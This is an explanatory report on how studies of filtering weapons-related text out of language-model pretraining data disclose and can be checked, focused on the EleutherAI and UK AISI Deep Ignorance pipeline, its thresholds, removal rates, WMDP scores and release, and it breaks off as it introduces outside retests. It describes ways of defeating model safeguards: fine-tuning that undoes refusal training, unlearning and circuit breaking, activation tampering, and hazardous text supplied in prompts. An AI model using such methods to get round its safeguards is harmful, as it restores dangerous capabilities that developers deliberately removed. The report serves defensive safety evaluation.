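# How Much Published Studies of Hazardous Pretraining-Data Filtering Reveal About Their Pipelines

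## What a data filter is made of and what it takes to check one

Pretraining data filtering means removing selected text from a language model's training data before training starts. Some AI developers use it to keep out text that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. What they publish about it ranges from a sentence in a product document to a full release of data, code and models.

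A language model is a program that predicts text. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of its training. Developers run a very large collection of documents, the corpus, through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Pretraining often ends with a shorter stage, called annealing or midtraining, that uses more selective data. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained on which requests to refuse. It learns this in post-training, when developers reward some kinds of answer and penalise others.

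### Why filter when a model can learn to refuse

A model trained to refuse hazardous requests still contains the hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) called refusal training the primary safeguard at the time and noted that attackers could get around it. Attacks now take more work but still succeed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that yielded more than 60,000 exploits against 19 AI systems in production. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are harder to protect because a user can switch off any monitoring software around the model and fine-tune it (train it further) until it stops refusing.

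Developers could instead try to remove the knowledge after pretraining, which researchers call unlearning. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make such safeguards last and found that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undid them. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) likewise describes unlearning as something an attacker can rapidly reverse and filtering as more durable. Filtering is meant to leave an attacker nothing to bring back, because the model never saw the text.

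Li and colleagues pointed out that users may simply restore the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that this takes relatively few resources for models of protein sequences. A mistake in filtering can also waste a training run, since a developer finds out what a filter did only after training a model on the remaining data. And any filter removes some harmless science. How much it removes, and how much benefit it brings, depends on a series of choices by the developer, most of which can't be seen in the finished model.

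### The steps of a filter

Building a filter starts with defining what it should remove. Much of the relevant science is dual-use: the same laboratory protocol can serve a vaccine team or a weapons programme, so no natural line separates hazardous material from the rest. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the AI developer Anthropic that used a "constitution", a written set of rules about CBRN content. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, targeted the biology knowledge measured by a public test called WMDP. They acknowledged that this left the hard question of where to draw the line to others.

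Next, developers need documents already labelled hazardous or harmless. They use some to build the filter and the rest to measure its accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 papers as hazardous examples and 66,360 general biology papers as harmless ones, both sets supplied by WMDP's creators. Because nearly all the examples were scientific papers, while a web corpus also holds lecture transcripts, news articles and exam questions, they had a language model rewrite papers in those forms. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing their classifiers, so they had a model write hazardous and harmless ones from scratch. Accuracy figures from either project measure performance on these documents and apply to the open web only to the extent that it resembles them.

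The next step is scoring. The tool that takes the least compute is a blocklist, a list of words and phrases whose presence marks a document for removal or further review. A classifier, usually a small trained model, takes more compute and scores each document on how likely it is to be hazardous. Compute limits which tools are practical at this stage. The classifier that did best in Chen and colleagues' accuracy test ran on a large model and would have taken too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller one. O'Brien and colleagues built a pipeline that applies a blocklist first and sends only the documents it catches to a classifier. The full pass took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100s, which are high-end AI chips.

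Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a document is removed. Lowering it removes more hazardous text but also more harmless text. Filters usually remove whole documents, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that this discards good text, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise good documents. Removing whole documents also means that the share of documents removed can differ from the share of tokens removed. If a filter mostly removes long scientific papers, 5% of documents could contain well over 5% of the tokens.

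How a pipeline replaces the text it removes affects any later comparison, because a model trained on less text overall, or less science, may do worse on a biology test for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered set from a larger pool so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on a small part of the corpus twice to reach the same token count. In one version, they also refilled the annealing data with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text roughly the same.

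The developer trains and tests the model only after these steps. The test requires a comparison model trained in the same way on the same corpus, but without the filter. Without that comparison, a low score on hazardous questions could just as well come from a small model or a short training run. The developer also has to test harmless abilities, especially ordinary biology and chemistry, which a filter that removes too much would damage first.

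### What a study can disclose

Each step leaves something that a developer can publish or keep back. There are nine items:

1. The target definition: the rule, or the test, that separates hazardous text from the rest.
2. The data sources for pretraining and for annealing.
3. The classifier and the labels behind it, including any blocklist.
4. The threshold.
5. The discarded fraction, with a note of whether it counts documents or tokens.
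6. The replacement data.
7. The model's size and the number of tokens in its training.
8. The test results, for the filtered model and the unfiltered comparison model alike.
9. The released code, data and models.

A developer can disclose some of these in detail and omit others. The protein study mentioned above documents its corpus, every model size and the full training settings, but its authors release no model weights, no filtered or withheld data and no fine-tuning code because they regard their central finding as a possible hazard. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model called Beam, is closer to a typical report. Its passage on safety filtering mentions automated steps to "detect, remove, or redact content", with personal data and sexual material as the named categories, and promises future detection tailored to "individual harms". This is a partial target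 definition, but the passage gives no classifier, threshold or discarded fraction and does not mention weapons.

### Why a threshold or a recall figure is not enough

Recall and precision measure how well a filter sorts documents. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. Developers who report accuracy tend to report one or both, and readers can easily mistake a high recall figure for a full description of the filter.

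In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 documents, 5,000 are hazardous. Two filters both have 98% recall, but the coarse one wrongly flags 5% of the harmless documents and the fine one 0.5%.

| | Coarse filter | Fine filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents removed | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Harmless documents removed | 49,750 | 4,975 |
| Total removed | 54,650 | 9,875 |
| Discarded fraction | 5.5% | 1.0% |
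| Precision | 9% | 50% |
| Hazardous documents left in | 100 | 100 |

The recall is the same, and one filter throws away more than five times as much text as the other. Nearly all the difference is harmless material. Because hazardous documents are so rare, a small error rate on the harmless ones swamps everything else. The quantities obey a simple relation:

discarded fraction = recall × hazardous share of the corpus ÷ precision

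For the coarse filter, that is 0.98 × 0.005 ÷ 0.09, or about 5.5%. Recall is only one of the three numbers needed for this calculation.

Adding a precision figure is of limited help, because precision depends on the mix of documents. On a test set of 5,000 hazardous and 5,000 harmless documents, the coarse filter flags 4,900 of the hazardous ones and 250 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 95%. On the corpus, its precision is 9%. Real data also show a gap between test set and corpus, though in a different direction. O'Brien and colleagues measured their blocklist at 98% recall and 44% precision on a test set in which a little over a third of the documents counted as hazardous. Those figures imply that it flagged roughly 70% of the harmless test documents, yet it flagged only 8.42% of all documents in the pretraining corpus. The test set contained many ordinary biology papers, which share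 a vocabulary with the hazardous ones, while most of the web is about other things, so readers could not have calculated the corpus rate from the test figures.

A threshold is even less informative on its own. Both invented filters could use a cut-off of 0.5 and still remove different numbers of documents, because the number removed depends on how many documents each classifier scores above the cut-off. O'Brien and colleagues set their threshold at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the annealing documents. Chen and colleagues highlight a threshold of 0.939 for Anthropic's filter. These thresholds don't show which filter was more lenient, because the scores come from different classifiers and have no common scale. Chen and colleagues don't report what fraction of the data was discarded, and it can't be calculated from the threshold alone.

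### WMDP, the usual stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Most of the published results rest on one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues had academics and technical consultants write it, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Their paper reports 4,157 questions, but the public set has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), so anyone comparing two studies should check that both used the same version.

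A public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard, so the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, and the creators removed anything their experts considered sensitive. By their account, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but a high score proves much less because the model may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order. To check whether the public questions are a good proxy, they withheld 122 biology questions too sensitive to publish and tested two models on them before and after unlearning. Accuracy on the private questions tracked accuracy on the public ones. This is decent support for the proxy, but it covers only biology, and the private questions came from the same writing process as the public ones.

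WMDP covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It has no radiological or nuclear section, so a WMDP score cannot support the radiological and nuclear parts of a claim about CBRN filtering.

A model can also do well on it without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. When they gave three language models the answer options without the questions, all three scored above 50%. On 405 of the 1,273 biology questions, all three models chose the right answer. Removing those questions lowered the score of their unfiltered comparison model from 52.79% to 43.20%. The true floor on the full set is therefore above 25%, and a filtered model that scores 35% or 40% may know very little about the subject.

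My last worry, circularity, is the one most specific to filtering. WMDP contains biology questions based on some of the same papers that O'Brien and colleagues used as hazardous examples, so a filter built from those papers has an advantage on the test. A drop in the score is good evidence that the filter removed what WMDP covers, but weaker evidence that it removed other kinds of hazardous text.

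### Four ways to check a claim

The easiest check is to redo the arithmetic, which requires only the published numbers. O'Brien and colleagues state that filtering added 0.83% to the computation for training, and they list the computation each part used. Adding up the parts and dividing by the training total gives the same figure. If a study gives recall, precision and discarded fraction for the same corpus, the reader can use the relation above to calculate the hazardous share and judge whether it is plausible. Redoing the arithmetic can expose an error or a missing figure, but it cannot show that the numbers describe what was actually done.

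Outsiders can retest a released model with its weights, a public test and fairly modest hardware. They can check whether the model gets the score its developer reported, and they can run tests the developer did not. To find out whether the filter caused the score, they also need the unfiltered comparison model. Retesting is less reliable when outsiders can reach a model only through a company's online service, because a wrong or missing answer may result from a lack of knowledge, refusal training or a monitor that blocked the reply.

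Rerunning the filter establishes what fraction of documents it discards. This requires the blocklist or classifier, the threshold and the original corpus, but the filter need not be run on the whole corpus. For a filter that removes around 8% of documents, a random sample of 100,000 gives the figure to within about 0.2 percentage points. Reading a few hundred of the flagged documents then gives a fair estimate of precision. Recall is much harder to check because the missed documents are mixed in with everything the filter kept. In the invented corpus, the coarse filter leaves 100 hazardous documents among some 945,000, about one in 9,500, so a checker would have to read around 95,000 documents to find ten of them. In practice, recall on a real corpus remains an estimate from labelled examples, even when everything is public.

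Retraining from scratch requires nearly all nine items and a lot of money. O'Brien and colleagues took about five days on 128 H100s to train one 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, and the contract for all their pretraining runs cost $476,000. Retraining is the only one of the four checks that shows whether the filter produces the reported effect when somebody else applies it. It is also the only one that can test that effect when the developer keeps the weights private. Training a smaller model would cost less, but the checker would then have to argue that the result carries over to the larger one.

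## The released EleutherAI and UK AISI pipeline, step by step

O'Brien and colleagues published something on all nine items, usually enough for an outsider to redo the arithmetic and often enough to redo the step itself. In the blog post announcing the work, they complained that developers who report filtering describe neither their methods nor how much data they remove. They said they could be more open because WMDP tests stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, which makes the details of a filter built around it fairly safe to publish. In their pipeline, a document counts as "hazardous" if it resembles the papers behind WMDP's biology questions.

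### The text that went in

O'Brien and colleagues first trained the models on about 500 billion tokens of DCLM, an English-language collection of web pages that its makers had already filtered for quality with a model. They used a deduplicated copy with 409,935,485 documents. Because DCLM had already been filtered once, the fractions discarded by the pipeline might be different for a rawer crawl of the web. The team trained only until the unfiltered model could answer half of WMDP's biology questions, and used the rest of the budget for filtering experiments.

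The annealing stage added 50 billion tokens. Half came from DCLM pages not used earlier in training. Another 11.45 billion came from Pes2o, a collection of scientific papers from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, and 8.43 billion came from Flan, a set of instructions paired with answers. Wikipedia supplied 3.68 billion and the question-and-answer site StackExchange 1.41 billion. Three tiny sets of biology, chemistry and physics questions made up the rest.

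The annealing mix contains more science than the mix it is modeled on, which comes from the open model OLMo 2. EleutherAI and UK AISI wanted the unfiltered model to do well on WMDP, so that filtering would have knowledge to remove. This is sensible experimental design, but it raises the share of annealing documents that a biology filter will catch. The pretraining figures are a better guide to how the same filter would affect an ordinary web corpus.

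### Stage one: 6,178 terms

O'Brien and colleagues built the blocklist from papers that WMDP's creators had judged hazardous. They set aside 15,231 of these papers for building the filter, gave each one to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and asked for scientific terms that would be unlikely to appear in general text. They then had the model check that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. Finally, they compared how often each term occurs in the hazardous papers and in general biology papers, and dropped those that were too common in the general papers, which left 6,178 terms.

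The pipeline applies the list by simple string matching, which runs quickly on ordinary processors. A document with two or more listed terms goes to the classifier, or is removed from the corpus if the developer has switched the classifier off. The rule as described does not adjust for length, so a longer document has more chances to trigger it.

The paper prints a random sample of 100 terms. Many are everyday laboratory supplies or parts of the immune system, and one is an entire research field. Asking a language model whether a term is relevant to biological risk evidently produces a broad list.

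### Stage two: a classifier taught partly by another model

The second stage is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text, which O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned to score each document between 0 and 1. It can process 8,192 tokens at a time, so they split longer documents into chunks. They removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold, so here too longer documents are more likely to be removed.

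They trained the classifier on 198,184 documents, of which 67,517 counted as hazardous. The hazardous documents were 15,231 original papers, 45,801 rewritten versions of papers, and 6,485 web pages that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled hazardous. The harmless ones were 59,041 original documents, 18,575 rewrites, and 53,051 web pages that Llama had labelled harmless. The classifier therefore learned from web pages that had each been labelled by another language model, not by a person.

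The harmless examples included texts on chemistry, physics, economics and law, as well as WMDP's collection on offensive cybersecurity, so the team trained the classifier to let chemistry and hacking material through. The experiment provides no evidence about the chemical, radiological or nuclear parts of CBRN filtering.

*Deep Ignorance* gives the classifier's training settings down to the random seed. It also says the researchers deliberately did little tuning because they worried about fitting the filter too closely to their own tests.

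### What each setting removed

The team tried three settings. The percentages below are theirs, and the document counts follow from multiplying them by the size of each collection.

| Setting | Threshold | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone ("strong") | none | 8.42% (34.5 million) | 9.36% (8.3 million) |
| Blocklist, then classifier ("weak") | 0.0105 | not listed | 4.96% (4.4 million) |
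| Blocklist, then classifier ("extra weak") | 0.5 | 0.94% (3.9 million) | 2.02% (1.8 million) |

A threshold of 0.0105 removes at least as much pretraining data as a threshold of 0.5 (0.94%) and no more than the blocklist alone (8.42%), so the missing figure must lie between those two percentages.

The filter names can mislead, because the "weak filter" model in the main results had the classifier applied only to its annealing data. Its pretraining data went through the blocklist alone, as in the "strong filter" model. Across both collections, the strong version lost about 8.6% of its documents and the weak version about 7.8%. The 4.96% figure for the weak filter covers only the annealing data, which is one-tenth of the training tokens. The release also includes a model with the classifier applied at both stages, labeled "e2e weak filter".

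A threshold of 0.0105 is very low for a score that runs from 0 to 1. Raising it to 0.5 keeps about 2.6 million of the annealing documents that the weak setting removed, or 59% of them. The classifier scored these documents as more likely harmless than hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately accepted heavy overfiltering to miss as little hazardous material as possible.

All these figures count documents, and the share of tokens was probably higher. The paper's compute estimates allow a rough guess. ModernBERT-Large has about 395 million parameters and does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. The computation reported for running the classifier on the pretraining corpus therefore corresponds to about 88 billion tokens, or about 17% of the corpus. Since the classifier processes only what the blocklist flags, the blocklist alone would remove about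 twice as large a share of tokens as of documents. The 17% may be an overestimate, because replacing that many tokens would mean repeating about a fifth of the remaining corpus, and the filtered models repeated only a small part of it. Anyone with the blocklist could check the figure by counting the tokens in the documents it flags.

The description also leaves unclear how the annealing data was refilled in the weak version. The weak setting removed 4.4 million documents, but only about 3.9 million documents were flagged by the blocklist and cleared by the classifier, and those were already in the mix. The refilled version either repeats some of them or includes extra documents from the pretraining corpus. Anyone rebuilding the weak filter's training data would have to find out which.

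### The 98% recall figure covers scientific papers

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on two sets of labelled documents:

| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and rewritten papers | 58.28% | 98.02% |
| The same, plus web pages labelled by Llama | 44.02% | 98.21% |

*Deep Ignorance* concludes that the filter is likely catching the vast majority of hazardous documents. This is reasonable for scientific papers, although the test papers come from the same collection as the papers that supplied the filter's terms. The second row does not confirm the conclusion for web pages, although it appears to.

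The web pages in that test came from a pool of about 75,000 that the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. The second test set contains 1,027 web pages labelled hazardous and 6,637 labelled harmless. The published percentages imply that this set adds about 1,027 correct flags and 6,636 false ones to the first, so the blocklist flagged essentially every page. Recall stayed high and precision fell because of how the team assembled the test. The blocklist's recall on web text, which makes up nearly all of the pretraining corpus, remains unmeasured.

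Measuring it would take a large labelled sample of pages that the blocklist let through. Llama could label the sample for a modest sum, and this seems the most valuable of the missing measurements.

The table of test results covers the blocklist, with one row per test set. It gives no precision or recall for the classifier, which made the final decision on the weak filter's annealing data.

### Oil prices and a basketball tournament

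O'Brien and colleagues print examples of removed documents in an appendix, two from each of six annealing sources, and these are the most vivid evidence about precision. They include a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19 and a Wikipedia article about a 2020 college basketball tournament that the organisers called off after the first day because of the pandemic. They also include a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering and a set of French translation exercises, one of which mentions drought monitoring.

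The other documents do concern biology or medicine. They include a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, an article on combining antibiotics and an explanation of how lung transplants fail. None has an obvious connection to weapons. The weak filter removed them even though the classifier had reviewed them and could have kept them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers write that their filters probably have high false-positive rates, and they offer some explanations. Pages about the social and economic effects of COVID-19 share vocabulary with virology papers. The classifier was trained only on English text, which may be why it misclassifies translation exercises. Most of the removed StackExchange posts they examined seemed to be false positives.

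Twelve documents are too few to estimate the filter's precision, especially with two drawn from each source regardless of how many the filter removed there. Semantic Scholar supplied only two of the twelve, although the researchers say it accounted for the vast majority of removed annealing documents. They also say they did not measure accuracy on the real training data because labelling enough of it would be a significant challenge.

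The paper's table of training data allows an estimate, however. Across the training, validation and test sets, Llama labelled 74,865 web pages that the blocklist had flagged, 8,538 of them as hazardous. If those pages are typical, the blocklist's precision on the web is about 11%, and roughly 30 million of the 34.5 million documents removed from the pretraining corpus would be harmless even by the standards of a broad filter.

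The estimate fits the other published figures well. If the blocklist flags 8.42% of the corpus and 11.4% of the flagged documents are hazardous, the hazardous documents it catches make up 0.96% of the corpus. The classifier removed 0.94% at a threshold of 0.5. Because the classifier learned from the same Llama labels, the agreement shows that the figures are consistent, but not that Llama labelled the pages correctly. A biologist could assess the labels by reviewing a few hundred of the pages.

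O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing so much text had so little effect on the models' performance on most general tests, and concluded that filtering too little is a more common danger than filtering too much.

### What "less than 1%" counts

Filtering accounts for 0.83% of the training computation when the classifier runs over both collections and 0.61% when it runs over the annealing data alone. About half of the larger figure comes from having a language model rewrite papers to create training examples. The classifier's pass over all the flagged documents accounts for only about 0.25% of the training computation.

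The filter's share of training compute depends on how training compute is counted. O'Brien and colleagues found that their training runs used 8.32 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 in the standard formula, mostly because they repeated some calculations to save memory. They divided by the larger number, which is fair as a description of what they ran. A developer whose training came close to the standard formula would get about 1.2% for the same filter.

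Filtering is a much larger share of the work when measured in chip time. The day and a half on 80 H100s comes to 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18% of the about 15,632 used to train one model. The two measures can differ this much because counting operations leaves out the time chips sit idle. Some of the day and a half probably went on the blocklist stage, which needs no H100s, so a better-organised run would use fewer chip-hours. But a small laboratory that rents chips by the hour and copies the published procedure should budget considerably more than 1% of its training cost for filtering.

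Two other factors could make filtering a smaller share of training compute. A developer can use one filtering run for every model it trains on the same corpus. The compute needed for scanning also depends on the amount of text, so for a model ten times the size trained on the same text, the percentage would be about a tenth as large.

### Details that the authors state in two ways

Publishing this much also exposes slips that a shorter account would have hidden. The main ones are these:

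| Detail | One statement | Another statement |
|---|---|---|
| Terms needed to flag a document | two or more | more than two |
| Test for keeping a term on the blocklist | percentage of hazardous papers with the term, divided by number of general papers with it | hazardous papers make up at least 40% of the term's occurrences |
| Papers that supplied the terms | 24,453 | 15,231 |
| Model that rewrote the papers | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
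| What the 0.83% covers | the classifier's filtering | the whole pipeline |
| Documents in the annealing mix | 89,061,637 (stated total) | 88,961,637 (sum of the listed sources) |

The flagging rule matters most to anyone who wants to reproduce the discarded fractions, because it determines whether documents with exactly two listed terms are flagged. The rule is probably "two or more" terms, the wording O'Brien and colleagues use in the pipeline description, an appendix and the blog post. They write "more than two" in the sentence that gives the percentages, and the pipeline diagram simplifies the rule by showing one blocked term as enough.

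The two tests for keeping a term can give opposite results. Suppose a term occurs in 152 of the 15,231 hazardous papers, or 1%, and in 100 general biology papers. Under the definition as written, its score is 1 ÷ 100, or 0.01, which is below the 0.4 cut-off, so the term is dropped. Under the explanation that follows, 152 of the 252 papers containing the term are hazardous, or 60%, so the term is kept. The printed sample includes common laboratory vocabulary that would be very unlikely to pass the first test, so the team probably did something closer to the second.

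The two paper counts probably differ because the larger one is the size of the original collection and the smaller one excludes papers held back for testing. But the validation and test sets contain 2,444 papers each, which should leave about 19,600 for training. The table of training data lists 15,231, more than 4,000 fewer.

The compute table lists the 70-billion-parameter Llama as the rewriting model, but the description of the training data names the 8-billion-parameter one. If the smaller model did the rewriting, the whole pipeline would have used about 0.5% as much compute as training, instead of 0.83%. The other two slips are harmless. A difference of exactly 100,000 documents in the annealing total looks like a typing error and doesn't noticeably change any of the discarded fractions.

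None of this undermines the main findings, and most of it should be easy to clear up because O'Brien and colleagues link to their filtering and evaluation code on GitHub. The code has to apply one flagging rule or the other, so it is better evidence of the rule than either sentence. Someone with the blocklist could also run both versions of the rule on a sample of the public corpus and see which one flags 8.42%.

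The peer-reviewed version, which O'Brien and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, still contains the conflicts. It repeats the same thresholds and discarded fractions, along with both versions of the flagging rule and of the keyword test. It adds the price of the computing contract and an experiment in which they fine-tuned models on the removed annealing documents with the highest classifier scores. This raised WMDP scores less than fine-tuning on WMDP's own expert-chosen papers did. The result is consistent with an imprecise filter, in which even the highest-scoring documents contain less of the tested material than those papers do.

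The conference version also has a shorter limitations section. That section omits the warning in the August 2025 version that the filters remove a significant amount of data and might change a model in ways that standard tests don't detect, although the filters had not changed.

### What is public and what is not

The models and data are on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. EleutherAI lists 18 models there, all with 6.9 billion parameters. Six went through both training stages without further safeguards. One of these is the unfiltered comparison model, and the other five differ only in how the team filtered their data. Four more models stop at the end of pretraining. Another six have an additional safeguard applied in post-training. For the remaining two, the team mixed deliberately false biology text into the training data.

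For most of these models, outsiders can also download intermediate checkpoints, 101 from pretraining and 11 from annealing. They can use these to track when a model acquires a piece of knowledge, or whether it fails to. The filtered and unfiltered models share every training setting except the data, as a fair comparison requires.

| Material | Availability |
|---|---|
| 18 models, most with checkpoints | public |
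| Unfiltered pretraining and annealing data | public |
| Filtering and evaluation code, training settings | public |
| Subsets of WMDP's biology questions that are harder to guess | public |
| Instructions given to Llama for building the blocklist and labels | printed in the paper |
| Expert-chosen hazardous papers | on registration with WMDP's creators |
| Full blocklist | 100 of 6,178 terms printed; no entry on Hugging Face |
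| Classifier's weights | no entry on Hugging Face |
| Filtered versions of the training data | no entry on Hugging Face |
| Removed documents | withheld, apart from printed samples |

A checker would most want the blocklist and the classifier's weights. O'Brien and colleagues' Hugging Face collection holds models, training data and test questions but neither of these, so the remaining place to look is the code repository. Without them, a checker can still build a similar filter, because the paper includes the instructions to Llama, the classifier's settings are published, and a researcher can register for the papers. But Llama may return somewhat different terms on a second run, and a classifier trained on different labels would put different documents above 0.0105. A rebuilt filter that discarded 8% or 9% of the pretraining corpus would be encouraging, but it would not reproduce the original.

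O'Brien and colleagues withheld the removed documents "in an abundance of caution". The documents come from collections that were public before the project began, so the team withheld only the information about which of them the filter removed. A biologist could estimate the filter's precision directly from a random sample of the removed documents, but the published samples are far too few for that.

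## What the released models showed and who has checked it

Outsiders can measure the filter's effect on a model more easily than they can rerun the filter, because anyone can download the filtered models and the unfiltered one and give them the same test. The models that went through both training stages have the same size (6.9 billion parameters) and amount of training (550 billion tokens), so any difference in their scores should come from the filter or from chance.

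### Two rebuilt versions of the test

Shortcuts such as picking the longest answer work well on WMDP's original biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues made two versions on which guessing is less effective.

The first keeps the multiple-choice format but drops the 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone, which leaves 868. Some shortcuts remain, because each of those models answered more than half of the full set correctly this way and would still get at least 232 of the 868 (27%) right.

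The second is a fill-in version, which the researchers call "Verified Cloze". They measure the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the other options, adjust for length, and count the question as correct if the right answer is the most probable. They excluded questions that make sense only with all the options in view, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, leaving 1,076 questions. Guessing scores 25% on this version too.

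### What the filter did to the scores

The model page for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the unfiltered comparison model, lists scores for 15 of the 18 models, and the most useful are below. MMLU tests general knowledge across 57 subjects. Circuit breaking is a safeguard added after pretraining that scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted subject.

| Model | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, fill-in | MMLU |
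|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Extra weak filter throughout | 38.02% | 29.37% | 44.13% |
| Weak filter throughout | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added in annealing | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | 29.49% | 29.09% | 43.61% |

On the fill-in version, the unfiltered model scored 11 points above guessing, while the models trained on data filtered by the blocklist or the weak filter scored within 2 points of guessing. On the multiple-choice version, the same filtered models kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing.

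The most likely reason for the difference is that multiple-choice scores partly reflect skill at taking multiple-choice tests. The unfiltered model's scores support this. Annealing, which included a large set of instructions paired with answers, raised its multiple-choice score from 38.25% to 42.97% but its fill-in score only from 36.06% to 36.34%. The fill-in version is therefore better evidence of what a model knows, but it is harder, so a filtered model could know a few of the facts and still score close to 25%.

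The table doesn't show which of the two main filters worked better. Blocking by terms alone did 12 questions worse on multiple choice and 25 better on the fill-in version, and chance could easily produce gaps of that size. The extra weak filter removed about a ninth as many pretraining documents as the blocklist but achieved around 60% of the blocklist's effect on both versions. Much of the text the blocklist removed evidently contributed little to the scores, which fits the earlier estimate that most of it was harmless.

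O'Brien and colleagues report no apparent loss of ability outside biology. The table mostly supports this, although the model trained with the blocklist throughout scored 1.71 points lower on MMLU than the unfiltered one. Lost biology knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because if all 57 subjects counted equally, scores on the four biology-related ones would have to drop by about 24 points each. Ordinary variation between training runs is a more likely explanation, since the model with the blocklist scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one when the team compared them at the end of pretraining. The release has only one model for each filter setting, so readers can't measure that variation or rule out a real loss of a point or two.

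EleutherAI also reports each model's average score on four general tests, which should be read with care. The model with the classifier added in annealing scores 1.83 points higher than the unfiltered one, but nearly all of the gap comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores swing widely for reasons unrelated to filtering. For example, annealing alone cut the unfiltered model's score from 63.03% to 47.08%.

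The models' scores on ordinary biology are more important. O'Brien and colleagues show these scores in a chart, but the Hugging Face table gives only an overall MMLU score. Because the models and the questions are public, an outsider could easily get the exact figures.

### Resistance to further training

These scores alone make a weak case for filtering. Circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice score more than any filter did, and a variant trained to withstand attacks matched the best filter on the fill-in version, scoring 24.44%. A developer can also add circuit breaking to a finished model without a new pretraining run.

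The case for filtering rests on how well filtered models resist tampering. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on the expert-chosen papers behind WMDP, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. On both versions of the test, the filtered models resisted this training better than the unfiltered model with circuit breaking did. The researchers reported a more than tenfold advantage over such post-training safeguards.

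Perhaps the clearest result in the paper came from training the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, much as a company might train a model on its own documents. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, although nobody was trying to defeat it, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. These results would be expected if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering keeps a model from learning it.

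One kind of tampering, interfering directly with the models' internal activity, did raise multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but it did not do the same for fill-in scores. The researchers suspect that the models had learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. They suspect that such tricks also explain why their attempt to improve on filtering by adding deliberately false biology text to the training data failed. Further training on the false text often raised the filtered models' scores, even though it should have taught them nothing true.

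O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much. Anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more, and each of their runs took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. They expect good training text to be the scarce resource. Collecting it could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time, and text about real weapons may be harder to assemble than WMDP's fairly harmless substitute. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it, and they say that how the effort spent collecting such text affects the results of training on it is poorly understood.

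### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering pretraining data does not remove hazardous text that a user puts in the prompt. To test whether filtered models could use such text, O'Brien and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the hazardous collection. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial for one with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

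Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the abstracts. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied the abstracts.

How much this matters depends on how people use the model. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. But they also note that AI agents increasingly search the web by themselves, so a model that lacks a fact can often look it up. A company that keeps its weights private could even make use of the weakness by filtering the knowledge out of the model and giving trusted users a database that puts it back.

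### Retests by another group

EleutherAI invited other researchers to look for cases where filtering holds up less well than EleutherAI's own tests suggest. A group led by Domenic Rosati at Dalhousie University has since published two retests, both of the claim about further training.

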